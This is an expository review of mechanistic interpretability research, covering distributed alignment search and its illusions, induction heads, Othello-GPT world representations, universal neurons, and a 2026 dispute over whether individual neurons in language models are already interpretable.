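So far, the researchers mostly proposed explanations after studying the neurons. Distributed alignment search, which Atticus Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2023, starts with an algorithm and searches for a place in the network where it could be happening. Suppose we think a model solves (4 + 1) × 2 by first adding the numbers in brackets. The search goes as follows:

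1. Run the model on (4 + 1) × 2 and on another problem, such as (3 + 6) × 5.
2. Choose a direction v of length 1 in the activation space. Give the first activation, b, the value that the second, s, has along v: new activation = b + (s·v − b·v)v.
3. Check whether the answer is now 18, which is what the algorithm gives if the sum in brackets becomes 9.
4. Adjust v to make such swaps succeed more often, and repeat over many pairs of problems.

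The final score is the share of swaps that give the predicted answer. The method can also use several directions together.

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that a swap can succeed through a route the model doesn't normally use. In the paper's toy network, an input x produces three hidden activations, (x, 0, x), and the output is twice the second plus the third, so it always equals x. The first neuron has no effect on the output, and the second is always zero.

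Suppose we swap the component along the direction that weights the first two neurons equally, from the input 5 into the input 1. The activations change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as it would if that direction carried the information. But the inputs differ along this direction only because of the first neuron, which is disconnected from the output, and the swap affects the output only through the second, which is inactive on every real input. The third neuron, which produces the output on real inputs, didn't change.

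Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in GPT-2, using unfinished sentences such as one in which Mary and John go to a shop and John gives something to someone, so the next word should be "Mary". They searched for a direction that represents which name came first. A direction in one MLP layer closed 46.7% of the gap between the scores of the two names, but only 13.5% after they removed its disconnected part. Swapping the whole layer did not close the gap at all. A direction in the residual stream worked much better, changing the model's answer 74.8% of the time, and 63.1% of the time without its disconnected part. They therefore accepted that the method can find real features if researchers have other evidence about where to look.

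In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) objected to the word "illusion". They pointed out that the MLP direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, and took this as a failure to find anything. Atticus Geiger also co-wrote the final version of the paper that the reply criticises.

The reply also claims that Makelov's test for illusions would reject the toy network's third neuron, even though everyone agrees that this neuron is the right answer. Removing the disconnected part of that direction leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and a swap along this remainder raises the output from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5. According to a footnote, Makelov's team stretched the remainder to length 1. The reply predicts that this would make matters worse, but stretching the remainder reverses the result. The swap then adds (0, 1.6, 0.8)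 to the activations and the output is 5, so the third neuron passes. The misleading direction also passes because its remainder points the same way, so the toy network can't show whether the test works.

Much of the remaining disagreement is about what a successful swap is supposed to prove. A swap that works through a dormant pathway does show that changing a direction changes the output, but it wrongly suggests that the model uses that direction when it reads ordinary text.

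### What testing on new cases can repair

Finding a direction using some examples and testing it on others rules out directions that only fit accidents in the training examples. It does not rule out a dormant pathway, which can work on new sentences as well as on old ones. Makelov and colleagues measured their MLP direction on sentences they had not used to find it, and the effect was still there.

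More flexible searches have a worse problem. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter et al., 2025) proves that, under mild conditions, any algorithm fits any network perfectly if the map between them can take any form. One condition is that different inputs always produce different activations. A flexible enough map can then recover the input from an activation, run the algorithm on it, and translate the result back, so the fit can be perfect even if the network doesn't run the algorithm itself.

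The researchers also tried this in practice, on a task about whether pairs of items match and on the Mary and John task. They got nearly perfect scores even from networks with random weights. They acknowledge that their proof resembles overfitting, where a method fits its training examples too closely. But their learned maps also worked on new data, so that test did not expose the problem.

Requiring the map to be linear, as ordinary distributed alignment search does, makes success much more informative. It also makes failure ambiguous, because the network might use the algorithm but store its steps in a non-linear form. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), Geiger, Harding and Icard report that nobody has found such a non-linear representation in a pretrained large language model. The restriction is therefore a sensible default for these models, though researchers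 who search mainly with linear maps would probably miss any exceptions.

New cases are most useful when rival explanations predict different results for them. Setting both inputs to 1 exposed the mistake about neuron R because the mistaken explanation predicted the wrong output for that case. A thousand more tests of the other three input combinations would not have exposed it. Testing new inputs cannot settle which of two circuits is the right explanation if the network contains both.

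### Where a fact is stored and where editing works

Sometimes researchers measure one thing and make a claim about another. In 2022, Kevin Meng and colleagues looked for where a language model stores facts by restoring activations in corrupted sentences, and the results pointed to the middle MLP layers. They then edited the weights of one such layer to change the model's answer. The edits worked, which seemed to confirm that the facts had been stored there.

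Peter Hase and colleagues tested that inference in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023). They found that where a fact appeared to be stored did not predict the best layer to edit. Edits could work well in layers where the restoration method had found little sign of the fact.

Makelov and colleagues showed that a swap along one direction is equivalent to a small change in the weights, of the kind Meng's team used. Such an edit can therefore work by activating a dormant pathway, whether or not the fact was stored in those weights. They also cite evidence that editing one fact often fails to change other facts that follow from it, which should change too if the edit had replaced the model's own record of the first fact.

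The restoration method may still be right about where a fact is stored, despite Hase's result, because the easiest place to edit a fact may be somewhere else. But a successful edit cannot confirm where a fact is stored if edits elsewhere work just as well.

### Disclosing the assumptions behind causal claims

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, want papers to say what has to be true for their evidence to support their conclusion. Economists already do this when they claim that one thing causes another. Under the proposal, a paper would:

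1. State in its abstract whether it makes a causal claim.
2. Name the strategy that supports the claim.
3. List the assumptions in a numbered section, with the evidence for each.
4. Test each core assumption, show how the conclusions change without it, or say what finding would count against it.
5. Discuss what would follow if the main assumptions failed.

For distributed alignment search, one assumption would be that the swap does not activate a dormant pathway. A high score can't establish this, because activating such a pathway can also produce one. Lin and Liu use the phrase "Validation is not identification" to summarise this point.

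Lin and Liu checked ten well-known papers and found none with a section on such assumptions, although six discussed them in part. Five treated a score as support for a causal claim without separating the two questions, and three separated them only partly. The two that kept them separate were critiques of existing methods. Lin and Liu chose the papers deliberately, and one person did the coding, so these figures don't show how common the problem is.

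A larger audit of 30 papers also found no section on assumptions, but it adds little evidence. Its two coders read only the abstracts and basic details such as the title and venue, so they would almost certainly have missed such a section in the main text. They judged that between 19 and 26 papers used a score in place of an argument, depending on how the researchers settled disagreements, but that is also hard to judge from an abstract.

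One objection Lin and Liu consider is that interpretability is engineering, not causal science. They reply that papers taking this view can avoid causal language. Another objection is that formal rules are premature. They reply that the proposal doesn't impose a particular theory of causation and only asks researchers to state assumptions their experiments already depend on. This seems right, since writing down an assumption takes little effort, even in a young field.

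It is harder to answer the objection that authors would fill the section with standard phrases. Lin and Liu suggest guidance to help reviewers tell real assumptions from perfunctory ones, but reviewers can do this only if they know what else might explain the result. In the permutation dispute, it would have been useful to state the assumption that no other mechanism would respond to the interventions in the same way. Stander and colleagues could then have tried the interventions on a network that worked differently, as Wu and Jaburi's team did the following year.

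## Claims that held up under later testing

Some interpretability claims have held up under years of retesting, usually in a narrower form. Three of the best known concern attention heads that continue repeated text, a network that keeps track of a board game, and neurons that recur when researchers train the same network again. In each case, most of the evidence came from a few tests.

### Induction heads

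*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) suggested that induction heads, the attention heads that help a model continue repeated text, might be responsible for most in-context learning in large transformers. In-context learning is a model's ability to predict better by using the text in its prompt, with no change to its weights.

Suppose the prompt is "The cat sat on the mat. The cat" and each word is one token. The mechanism needs two heads in different layers:

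1. A head in an earlier layer adds to each token's residual stream a record of the token before it. The stream for "sat" now holds the information that "cat" came just before.
2. At the final "cat", the induction head looks for an earlier position whose record matches the current token. It finds "sat".
3. The induction head copies "sat" into its output, which makes the model more likely to predict "sat" next.

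The induction rule works for any tokens, so researchers identify induction heads by giving a model a random sequence twice and checking which heads follow the rule when the sequence repeats. An ordinary one-layer transformer can't have induction heads, because they use information that an earlier layer wrote.

Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning by comparing a model's loss on the 50th token of a text with its loss on the 500th. They tracked this gap in 34 transformers during training. In those with more than one layer, the gap jumped from under 0.15 to about 0.4 early on, and induction heads formed in the same short window. A gap of 0.4 means the model typically gives the right token about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50.

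The timing is weaker evidence than it looks, because models might learn at that point to use one layer's output in another, which would produce induction heads and many other mechanisms together. Olsson and colleagues raised this possibility. Their best reply was an experiment in which they altered attention so that a head could match on the token before each position, which makes step 1 unnecessary. With this change, one-layer models developed in-context learning, and deeper models developed it earlier. The use of one attention layer's output in another can't explain the result in a model with only one.

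They also deleted induction heads from small models. In models without MLP layers, nearly all of the in-context learning disappeared. They rated their own evidence as follows:

| Claim | Small models, attention only | Small models with MLP layers | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads contribute to in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, from correlation and knowledge of the mechanism |
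| They account for most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, from correlation |

A rating of "medium" is generous for the evidence that induction heads provide most in-context learning in large models, since the team deleted no heads from those models and had only about 15 snapshots of each one's training. They did find suggestive examples in a model with 13 billion weights. One head that copied random text also matched words with their translations in another language. Another put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines that followed the same pattern as the current one. These examples show that induction heads can do more than copy, but not how much of the model's in-context learning they provide.

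### Whether other heads matter more

In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared two proposed mechanisms of in-context learning, induction heads and function vector heads. The output of function vector heads represents the task that the examples in a prompt demonstrate. For example, researchers can average the output of these heads over many prompts that list countries with their capitals, then add that average to a run in which the capitals are shuffled. The model still tends to answer with the right capital.

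Researchers studied 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion weights, on 19 tasks with ten examples in each prompt. At first, deleting induction heads hurt accuracy more than deleting random heads did, as the original theory would predict. But heads that score highly as induction heads also tend to score fairly highly as function vector heads, and vice versa. When the researchers spared the top function vector heads, deleting induction heads in models with more than a billion weights hurt accuracy about as much as deleting random heads. Deleting function vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still hurt accuracy a lot.

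The original measure was the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens. On that measure, induction heads instead mattered more than function vector heads in models with more than 345 million weights, though their lead shrank as models grew. In the smallest models, neither type mattered more than random heads, which fits poorly with the strong results from small models in 2022. Much of the disagreement therefore comes from using "in-context learning" for two different abilities.

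The comparison on learning from examples probably favours function vector heads a little, because Yin and Steinhardt picked those heads by their effect on the model's answers to such tasks, but picked induction heads by where they attend in random text. Using separate tasks for picking and testing reduces this advantage but doesn't remove it. Even so, the claim that induction heads drive learning from examples in large models looks wrong.

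Induction heads may still matter during training. In the Pythia models, they appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000. Function vector heads appeared around step 16,000, and many function vector heads had started out as induction heads. Researchers could test whether this stage is necessary by blocking induction heads during training and checking whether function vector heads still form.

Other work supports a narrower role for induction heads. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports an experiment that deleted induction heads from three models as they predicted artificial token sequences. The models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights fell to chance, and the one with 3 billion did much worse. Deleting the same number of other heads had little effect. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025), Muşat, Pimentel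 and colleagues proved that the weights of a simplified transformer stay within a 19-dimensional subspace during training. In their experiments, only three of these dimensions accounted for the appearance of an induction head. They also derived a testable prediction that the time until one appears grows with the square of the prompt's length.

Transformers of many sizes develop and use heads that continue repeated patterns, and this part of the claim has lasted. The mechanism inside the network can vary, so "induction head" names the behaviour rather than one particular mechanism. In GPT-2, Olsson and colleagues saw signs of a second method, in which the earlier head finds the previous copy of the current token and passes on its position, and the induction head then looks one place further along.

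### Othello-GPT

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) asked in *Emergent World Representations* whether a model trained only to continue sequences also keeps track of what the sequences describe. They used Othello, a game in which two players place black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board and flip any opposing discs that they trap between two of their own. The researchers trained a small transformer on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each game was given as a list of squares such as "E3", without the board or the rules.

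The model's top prediction was a legal move 99.99% of the time, compared with about 7% before training. To check that it had not memorised games, the team chose one of the four possible opening moves and trained another copy without any games that began with it. That copy's top prediction was still legal 99.98% of the time.

The team then trained probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. Probes with a small hidden layer had an error rate of 1.7% at the best layer. When the same kind of probe was trained on a copy of the model with random weights, the error rate never fell below 25%.

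In the most convincing test, Li and colleagues adjusted the activations until the probe's output showed that one disc had changed colour, then let the model continue. If the model uses its record of the board, its predicted moves should be legal on the altered board. They mostly were, even when no legal game could reach that board. A model that relied on memorised patterns from real games would have had no patterns to use in those positions.

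### A linear version of the board

Othello-GPT looked like a counterexample to the linear representation hypothesis because linear probes for its board state had error rates above 20%. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the probes did poorly because their labels marked discs as black or white, whereas the model represents whether a disc belongs to the player about to move.

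Suppose one direction gives +1 for the current player's disc and −1 for the opponent's. Then +1 means a black disc on Black's turn and a white disc on White's turn. A linear probe for "black" trained on both players' turns gets contradictory examples, so it can learn which squares are empty but not the colours of the discs. About 53% of squares are empty on average, so identifying those and guessing the colours of the rest would give about 76% accuracy. The linear probes for black and white peaked at 75%. With the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty", accuracy rose to 99.6%.

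The new labels were simple, and the interventions tested them separately. Both facts count against the objection that a researcher who keeps trying new labels will eventually make a linear probe work. Nanda and colleagues changed a disc's colour by adding a single direction to the activations at each layer. The model's list of legal moves then contained 0.10 errors on average, compared with 2.72 when they left the activations alone and 0.12 with the earlier, more complicated method. They also erased discs, which the earlier study had not tried, with 0.02 errors on average.

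This study was only partly independent, because it used the original network and Martin Wattenberg worked on both papers. Later studies tested more models. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports a linear representation of the board even in a one-layer Othello model. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025), Yuan and Søgaard trained seven language models of different designs, including versions of Llama 2 and Mistral, on the game and found that all of them learned similar features of the board.

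### One world model or many local rules

Nanda and colleagues also found evidence against the simplest account, in which the model works out the board and then uses it to find legal moves. From about the middle of the game, the right moves sometimes appeared at an earlier layer than the complete board, and this became more common as the game went on. Late in the game, most of the board is full and an empty square is more likely to be legal, so the model may use shortcuts that depend on only a few squares. But changing the model's representation of the board late in the game still changed the predicted moves as expected, with 0.11 errors on average, so the model seems to use both the board and the shortcuts.

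The model's record of the board might also come from many small rules, such as one that B4 is legal if C4 holds an opposing disc and D4 holds one of the player's own. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) looks for neurons that follow rules of this type. Several hundred such rules could together track the board accurately, and probes and interventions would give the same results as for a single general procedure. To tell the two apart, researchers could look for unusual positions where the small rules should make specific mistakes.

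The original paper's claim that these networks represent the board and use it to choose moves has therefore held up well. Some people took the result as evidence that chatbots have an internal model of the world, which is a much larger claim. An Othello board has 64 squares with three possible states each, and whether a move is legal depends on the state of the board. Ordinary text rarely depends so completely on anything so simple. The seven language models learned the board only after training on Othello games.

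### Neurons that recur across training runs

The claim that different networks learn the same parts has narrowed more than the other two claims. Olah and colleagues suspected in 2020 that analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks. If the strongest version were true, researchers could compile a "periodic table of visual features" and look up the parts of each new network. Olah and colleagues warned that a high correlation between two neurons would not prove the claim, because a detector for fur and a detector for dogs' bodies would be active on many of the same images.

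There was already evidence that the match was only partial. Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015), in *Convergent Learning*, trained four copies of an image network from different random starting weights. (This is a different team from the one that built Othello-GPT.) The copies were almost equally accurate, all within 0.2 percentage points of each other. For each neuron in one copy, the researchers looked for the most similar neuron in the same layer of another. The share with no match above a correlation of 0.5 was:

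| Layer | Neurons without a match |
|---|---|
| 1 | 17% |
| 2 | 37% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 4 | 92% |
| 5 | 75% |

The first layer alone would have suggested that copies of a network mostly learn the same neurons. Small groups of neurons matched better across copies than single neurons did. In the first layer, the researchers could predict a neuron in one copy fairly well from about five neurons in another. They concluded that the copies share small subspaces, each covered by a few neurons, but divide those subspaces among neurons differently.

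Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, ran a stricter test on language models. They compared five versions of GPT-2 that differed only in their random seed, using 100 million tokens of text. With tens of thousands of candidates, most neurons will have a moderately good match by luck. The researchers therefore also looked for matches among random mixtures of each layer's neurons, and subtracted that score:

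excess correlation = best match among real neurons − best match among random mixtures

A neuron counted as universal if its excess correlation, averaged over the other four models, was above 0.5. In GPT-2 medium, only 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (1.3%) qualified. The share was about 1.3% in a small Pythia model and 4.2% in GPT-2 small. The models being compared had the same design and training data, which favoured finding universal neurons.

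The team had expected universal neurons to be easier to interpret, and this seems to be right. Many had an obvious role, such as responding to a particular letter, to a comma just before the current token, or to medical text. They also tended to be inactive most of the time and occasionally very active, as one would expect of neurons with a specific role.

Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, repeated the analysis on the small GPT-2 with less text. Near the end of the training period they examined, 5.7% of neurons were universal at a threshold of 0.5, compared with 11.3% at 0.4 and 2.4% at 0.6. Gurnee and colleagues had already acknowledged that no single threshold is correct. Because the new study used the same family of public models, it shows that others can repeat the analysis, but not that new training runs would give the same result.

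Nandan and colleagues also report that deleting all the universal neurons substantially disrupted the model's predictions, while deleting all the others changed very little. If that is right, the small GPT-2 can predict almost as well without about 94% of its neurons. That would be astonishing, and someone should check it before anyone relies on it.

### Whether the same features hide in different neurons

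Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025) point out in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* that two networks could learn the same features but have few matching neurons, because they could store those features in different combinations. If a neuron in one network responds to a single feature, and its best match in the other responds equally to n unrelated features, including that one, their correlation is 1/√n. This is 0.58 for three features and 0.45 for five, which would fail a threshold of 0.5.

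Researchers trained pairs of toy models on 64 invented features and confirmed that the two models in a pair spread their common features over neurons differently. They then trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on each model and compared dictionary entries instead of neurons. The match improved for models with 16 or 32 neurons but got worse for those with 8, possibly because those pairs had fewer features in common. In real image networks, the match improved in both tested layers of one design. In the other design, it improved in a late layer and got worse in a middle one. Differences in how models spread features over neurons explain some of the missing matches, but nobody can yet say how many.

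McCann derives a looser version of universality from the rotation theory, in which two networks count as having learned the same features if some rotation lines up their directions. This version is reasonable for the residual stream, but it can't support a claim about individual neurons in MLP layers.

Two studies from October 2026 tested whether dictionary entries recur when the tool is retrained on the same network, so they are not evidence about universality. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) reports that 92% of entries in a small SAE dictionary had a match when the researchers retrained the SAE from another seed, but only 55% did in a dictionary 64 times as large. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) examined transcoders, which are relatives of SAEs that learn to imitate an MLP layer. Only about 22,000 entries in a million-entry dictionary recurred across seeds,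 and in most settings more than half of the recurring entries corresponded to single neurons. These results help to show which entries a researcher can trust, but a second network might have quite different neurons.

Later testing supports the finding that a few percent of neurons recur clearly across training runs of the same design, and that groups of neurons or directions recur more often. How much more often depends on how freely the method can combine neurons before comparing them. Simon and colleagues, who are optimistic about universality, accept that its extent is "not fully known" and that apparent convergence depends on the measure, as the dispute over the Platonic representation hypothesis showed.

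### What the survivors have in common

It is tempting to conclude that claims last if they start from a narrow experiment, predict something unexpected and allow outsiders to reproduce them. The information bottleneck theory is a useful check on this idea, because its claim about two phases of training failed:

| Claim | Narrow original experiment | Unexpected prediction that succeeded | Outsiders reproduced it | Result in other networks |
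|---|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads | Partly; the best evidence came from small models | One-layer models learn from context once attention can match on the previous token | Yes | The heads recur, but their importance changes with model size |
| Othello board | Yes | Editing the board changes the moves, even on impossible boards | Yes | The board appears in seven other models |
| Recurring neurons | No, the claim covered all models and tasks | Recurring neurons are easier to interpret | Partly, with the same public models | The share varies from about 1% to 4% |
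| Two phases of training | Yes | Layers lose information about the input late in training | Yes | The second phase often disappears with ReLU |

The failed claim had all three supposed advantages. The accepted account of modular addition also began with careful work on a tiny network, but later researchers challenged its description of the algorithm. Reproducing a result in the original setting mainly rules out mistakes and luck. The claims about induction heads and the Othello board gained much more support from tests they could easily have failed, in which researchers changed something the original experiment had held fixed, such as the network's design.

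Saying that a claim "held up" is also generous if it had to be narrowed. Researchers can almost always narrow a theory about all networks to some smaller claim that is true, so how much of the original claim held up is more informative than whether any of it did. By that standard, the Othello result has done far better than universality.

### Claims that nobody has retested

Three well-known successes can't show what proportion of interpretability claims are sound. They are a small, hand-picked sample, and people remember them partly because they lasted.

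Counting refutations doesn't show how many claims held up, because it groups claims that survived retesting with claims that nobody has retested. Suppose researchers publish 100 sweeping claims, and others retest 30 of them. Ten survive and 20 fail. Counting refutations suggests that 80% of the claims still stand, but only 33% of the retested claims held up. The true figure for all 100 could be anywhere from 10%, if every untested claim is false, to 80%, if every one is true.

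The 33% would be a good estimate only if researchers chose what to retest at random, but they tend to choose claims that are famous, suspicious or easy to check. Othello-GPT has 25 million weights, and its makers published the code, so a student can examine it. Few outsiders could examine Anthropic's 13-billion-weight model from the induction-head study. Successful retests may also be easier to find than failed ones, since a researcher who can't reproduce a result may suspect their own mistake and never publish.

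A better record would start from a list of claims that someone compiled without knowing which had held up, such as every general claim about neural networks in one conference's interpretability papers. Researchers could then retest a random sample on networks the original papers did not use. Without such a record, several years without refutation are good evidence for a claim only if people had the means to refute it and tried.

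## A current case: the claim that neurons are already interpretable

Researchers have had only a few weeks to retest the claim that people can already understand most neurons. Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability startup Goodfire, published it in October 2026. By the end of November, Goodfire had released a technical companion paper, and several outside researchers had published evidence or arguments on the subject. Nobody can yet judge the claim by its track record, so readers have to rely on the criteria.

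### The evidence for the older view

Olah and colleagues introduced superposition with a single circuit in InceptionV1. One layer contains a neuron that detects cars. In the next layer, the car signal seemed to spread over a set of neurons that mostly responded to dogs. This was strange because the network already had a clean car neuron and then apparently mixed its signal with something unrelated. Olah and colleagues suggested that this let the network use fewer neurons, since cars and dogs rarely appear in the same photograph. If a car activates four neurons for different kinds of dog at once, and no dog does, a later neuron can detect cars by responding only when all four are active.

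Cammarata found this circuit with Olah in 2019 and now thinks they misread it. Their explanation needs a later neuron that decodes the combination as a car, and according to Cammarata there isn't one. Cammarata never saw another circuit like it and knows of no other published example. InceptionV1 is public, so other people can check the connections. If Cammarata is right, the original example of superposition was a mistake. The evidence for superposition would still include the toy models, which show that training can produce it, and the neurons in small language models that seem to jointly represent compound words.

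The other evidence came from attempts to describe neurons in language models. When Anthropic researchers had a person rate neurons in 2023, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about what it did. In the same year, Cammarata started a project at OpenAI in which GPT-4 described each neuron in an older model, GPT-2 XL, and used the description to predict the neuron's activations. The most generous measure counted a neuron as interpretable if it scored above 0.7, where 1 is perfect, on a mixture of random text and the passages that activated it most. About 1.7% of neurons met that threshold. On random text alone, about 0.2% did.

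Low scores can mean that neurons have no simple description, or that they have one but the describer isn't good enough to find it. Low scores are not direct evidence of superposition, because a neuron can be hard to describe for other reasons.

### Recursive generalization

Under superposition, the things that share a neuron would be close to arbitrary. Cammarata proposes a different process, recursive generalization, in which a neuron learns one thing and then extends to related things. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might well call it polysemantic, but its training history shows how it developed.

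Cammarata has also reinterpreted the neuron that responds to cats and cars. According to *Media Monitor*, the new explanation is that the neuron detects a V shape common to both. Researchers could test this by checking whether it responds to V shapes that belong to neither. The explanation also has to account for the neuron's response to cat legs, which Olah and colleagues listed in their original description.

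The most substantial experiments in the essay are on image networks. In the original research, almost no neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata blames design flaws that made the network's later layers overflow and weak tools that made those layers look harder to interpret than they were. In a network with a better design but the same size and training data, 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes, and the larger networks had separate neurons for particular kinds of car where the smaller ones had one neuron for many kinds.

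Superposition could have passed this test, because a network with too little room should start to combine unrelated things. The coarser car neurons don't settle the matter, since toy models that run out of room also merge features that tend to occur together. The absence of unrelated mixtures is the important result, but accepting it means relying on Cammarata's judgement of what is legible.

The word "already" in the essay's title also overstates the case for this network, whose last layer became clean only after Cammarata changed the design. With the original design, the deep layers were still messy after retraining. Cammarata tracked the least legible neurons in those layers and found that they were expanding to cover neighbouring concepts in a reasonable way.

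### Poles, jobs and the 90% estimate

Neurons in most current language models are more complicated than the ones in InceptionV1. Each calculates two weighted sums of its inputs, the gate g and the up value u, and combines them:

activation = SiLU(g) × u

SiLU is a smooth relative of ReLU. It leaves large positive numbers nearly unchanged and turns large negative ones into small negative numbers. For example:

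| Gate g | Up value u | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 5.7 |
| 3 | −2 | −5.7 |
| −3 | 2 | −0.3 |
| −3 | −2 | 0.3 |

A neuron's activation can therefore be strongly positive or strongly negative. Positive activations add the neuron's output vector to the residual stream, and negative ones subtract it. Cammarata treats these as two poles of the neuron and counts their functions separately.

In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open Chinese model, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. Counting by pole gives a higher figure than counting by neuron. If the two poles of a neuron were independent, only 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of neurons would have one main job at each pole, and those two jobs might be unrelated.

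Even one pole can combine two different cases. Gerstner and Schütze (2026), who present *GLUScope*, a tool for studying these neurons, point out that the gate and up values have four combinations of signs, which sometimes have quite different functions. In the table, the two combinations with a negative gate give weak activations, so an audit that ignores weak activations will mostly miss them.

Cammarata says the 90% figure should not be held "too tightly". It depends on the layer, on how weak an activation can be and still count, and on what counts as one thing. A neuron for the *Titanic*, for instance, also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Counting only strong activations, Cammarata estimates from small samples that about 97% of neurons are not arbitrary mixtures. The essay includes a figure because early reviewers felt lost without one.

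The tool caused some of the apparent failures. The *Titanic* neuron seemed to have unrelated functions, but it was often detecting that the next word would be "boat", and the tool used only earlier words. Corrections like this are legitimate, but if researchers look harder at neurons that seem to fail than at neurons that seem to pass, the estimate of how many neurons are interpretable will drift upwards.

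Much also depends on whether a neuron's job means what activates it or what it then does. Shone and Dunlap, working in Anthropic's fellowship programme, give the example of a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B that is active both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and for the writer of John's Gospel. The neuron is polysemantic if judged by its inputs, but has one job if judged by its output, which is to add "John". An automated description based on its inputs did not mention the name.

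Considering a neuron's output makes sense because that is how the neuron affects the rest of the model. But the 2023 projects judged neurons by their inputs, and they used different models, tools and pass marks. The change from 1.7% to 90% therefore does not measure how much more interpretable neurons have become.

### The separate claims in the essay

The essay makes at least five claims, and the evidence for them varies:

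| Claim | Main evidence |
|---|---|
| The car circuit does not show superposition | A second look at one circuit |
| An image network can be legible throughout | Retrained versions of InceptionV1 in many sizes |
| Most neurons in modern language models have one main job | Preliminary audits, with percentages for one model |
| When a neuron has several jobs, they are usually related | Examples, some of them followed during training |
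| Researchers should study neurons directly | Results from several teams on a few tasks |

The claim that jobs are related conflicts most directly with superposition in neurons. The claim about one main job conflicts with superposition less than it seems to, because 90% of a layer's poles could each have one main job while the layer still stored thousands of extra features in the other 10%, or in weak activations spread over many neurons.

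The title makes a universal claim about neural networks, and there are known exceptions. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* compared neurons in AlexNet, an image network from 2012, with principal components, the directions along which activations vary most. The top principal components accounted for more of what the network does than the top neurons, and people in a user study found them easier to interpret. Cammarata could reply that AlexNet has an old design too. That reply is plausible, but it narrows the claim to networks with good designs, and someone would have to say in advance which designs those are.

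### Whether the companion paper's tests could have failed

Tigges and colleagues, a Goodfire team that includes Cammarata, list three ways in which neurons could have turned out to be unusable:

1. Single neurons might rarely have an identifiable role, so that the meaningful units would be groups of neurons or other directions.
2. Each neuron might respond strongly to such a wide range of inputs that no short description covers them.
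3. Descriptions might be too imprecise to predict when a neuron fires and how strongly.

They tested for each on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. In this design, each MLP layer contains many small networks called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them.

Ablating the weakest 92.2% of activations among neurons in the chosen experts raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. Most of a neuron's influence came from activations above its 97th percentile or below its 3rd. If activations had followed a bell curve, the strongest 7.8% would have contained only about 38% of the total squared activation, and deleting the rest would probably have done serious damage.

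The experiment refutes the idea that everything a layer computes is spread evenly over its neurons. It is much weaker evidence against superposition, which also assumes that features are rarely active. Suppose a neuron responds to five unrelated features, each present on 0.5% of tokens. The neuron is then active on only about 2.5% of tokens, so it would still look very sparse. Since both theories predict sparse neurons, the likelihood ratio is close to 1.

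Whether a 2.9% rise in loss is small depends on the comparison. In early scaling studies, language models' loss fell roughly as the 0.05 power of training compute. At that rate, a 2.9% rise is equivalent to training the model with about 56% of the compute. The paper also has a section on restoring reasoning with "double-negative" activations, in which the gate and up values are both negative. This suggests that some weak activations matter more for reasoning than the average loss indicates.

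Tigges and colleagues traced which earlier neurons drive each neuron and which later neurons use its output, then grouped similar cases into modes. Most neurons had only one mode, or one that mattered far more than the others. Exceptions included a Colorado neuron with a rare tornado mode. A supporter of recursive generalization could call the two words related because both end in "ado", but a skeptic could reply that almost any two words have something in common.

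Finally, AI agents ran experiments on neurons and wrote a description of each. Another model then used the descriptions in three tests:

- **Detection.** It distinguished passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy.
- **Simulation.** It predicted strong activations token by token. Replacing the real activations with these predictions repaired 73% of the damage from deleting the neuron, measured against the most that could be repaired.
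- **Writing.** It wrote text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

These tests could have failed, and similar ones mostly did in 2023, so the results are good evidence that people or AI agents can describe neurons in this model. But a neuron that responds to two unrelated things could pass all three tests. The description "cat faces or the fronts of cars" would identify the right pictures, and an agent that knew about only one of the two could still produce a very strong activation. Random text is also an easy comparison. Passages about other shipwrecks would better test the description of the *Titanic* neuron.

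The paper's conclusion is more careful than the essay's title. It says that a neuron's important activations serve a small set of functions, and that "some neurons are genuinely polysemantic".

### Comparisons with random directions and learned dictionaries

Tigges and colleagues include baselines from random directions, though their abstract gives figures only for neurons. The comparison matters because people can find convincing themes in random directions, as the 2021 work on BERT showed. In the detection test, a score of 95% for neurons would be weak evidence that they are interpretable if an agent's descriptions of random directions reached 90%, and much stronger evidence if those descriptions reached 55%.

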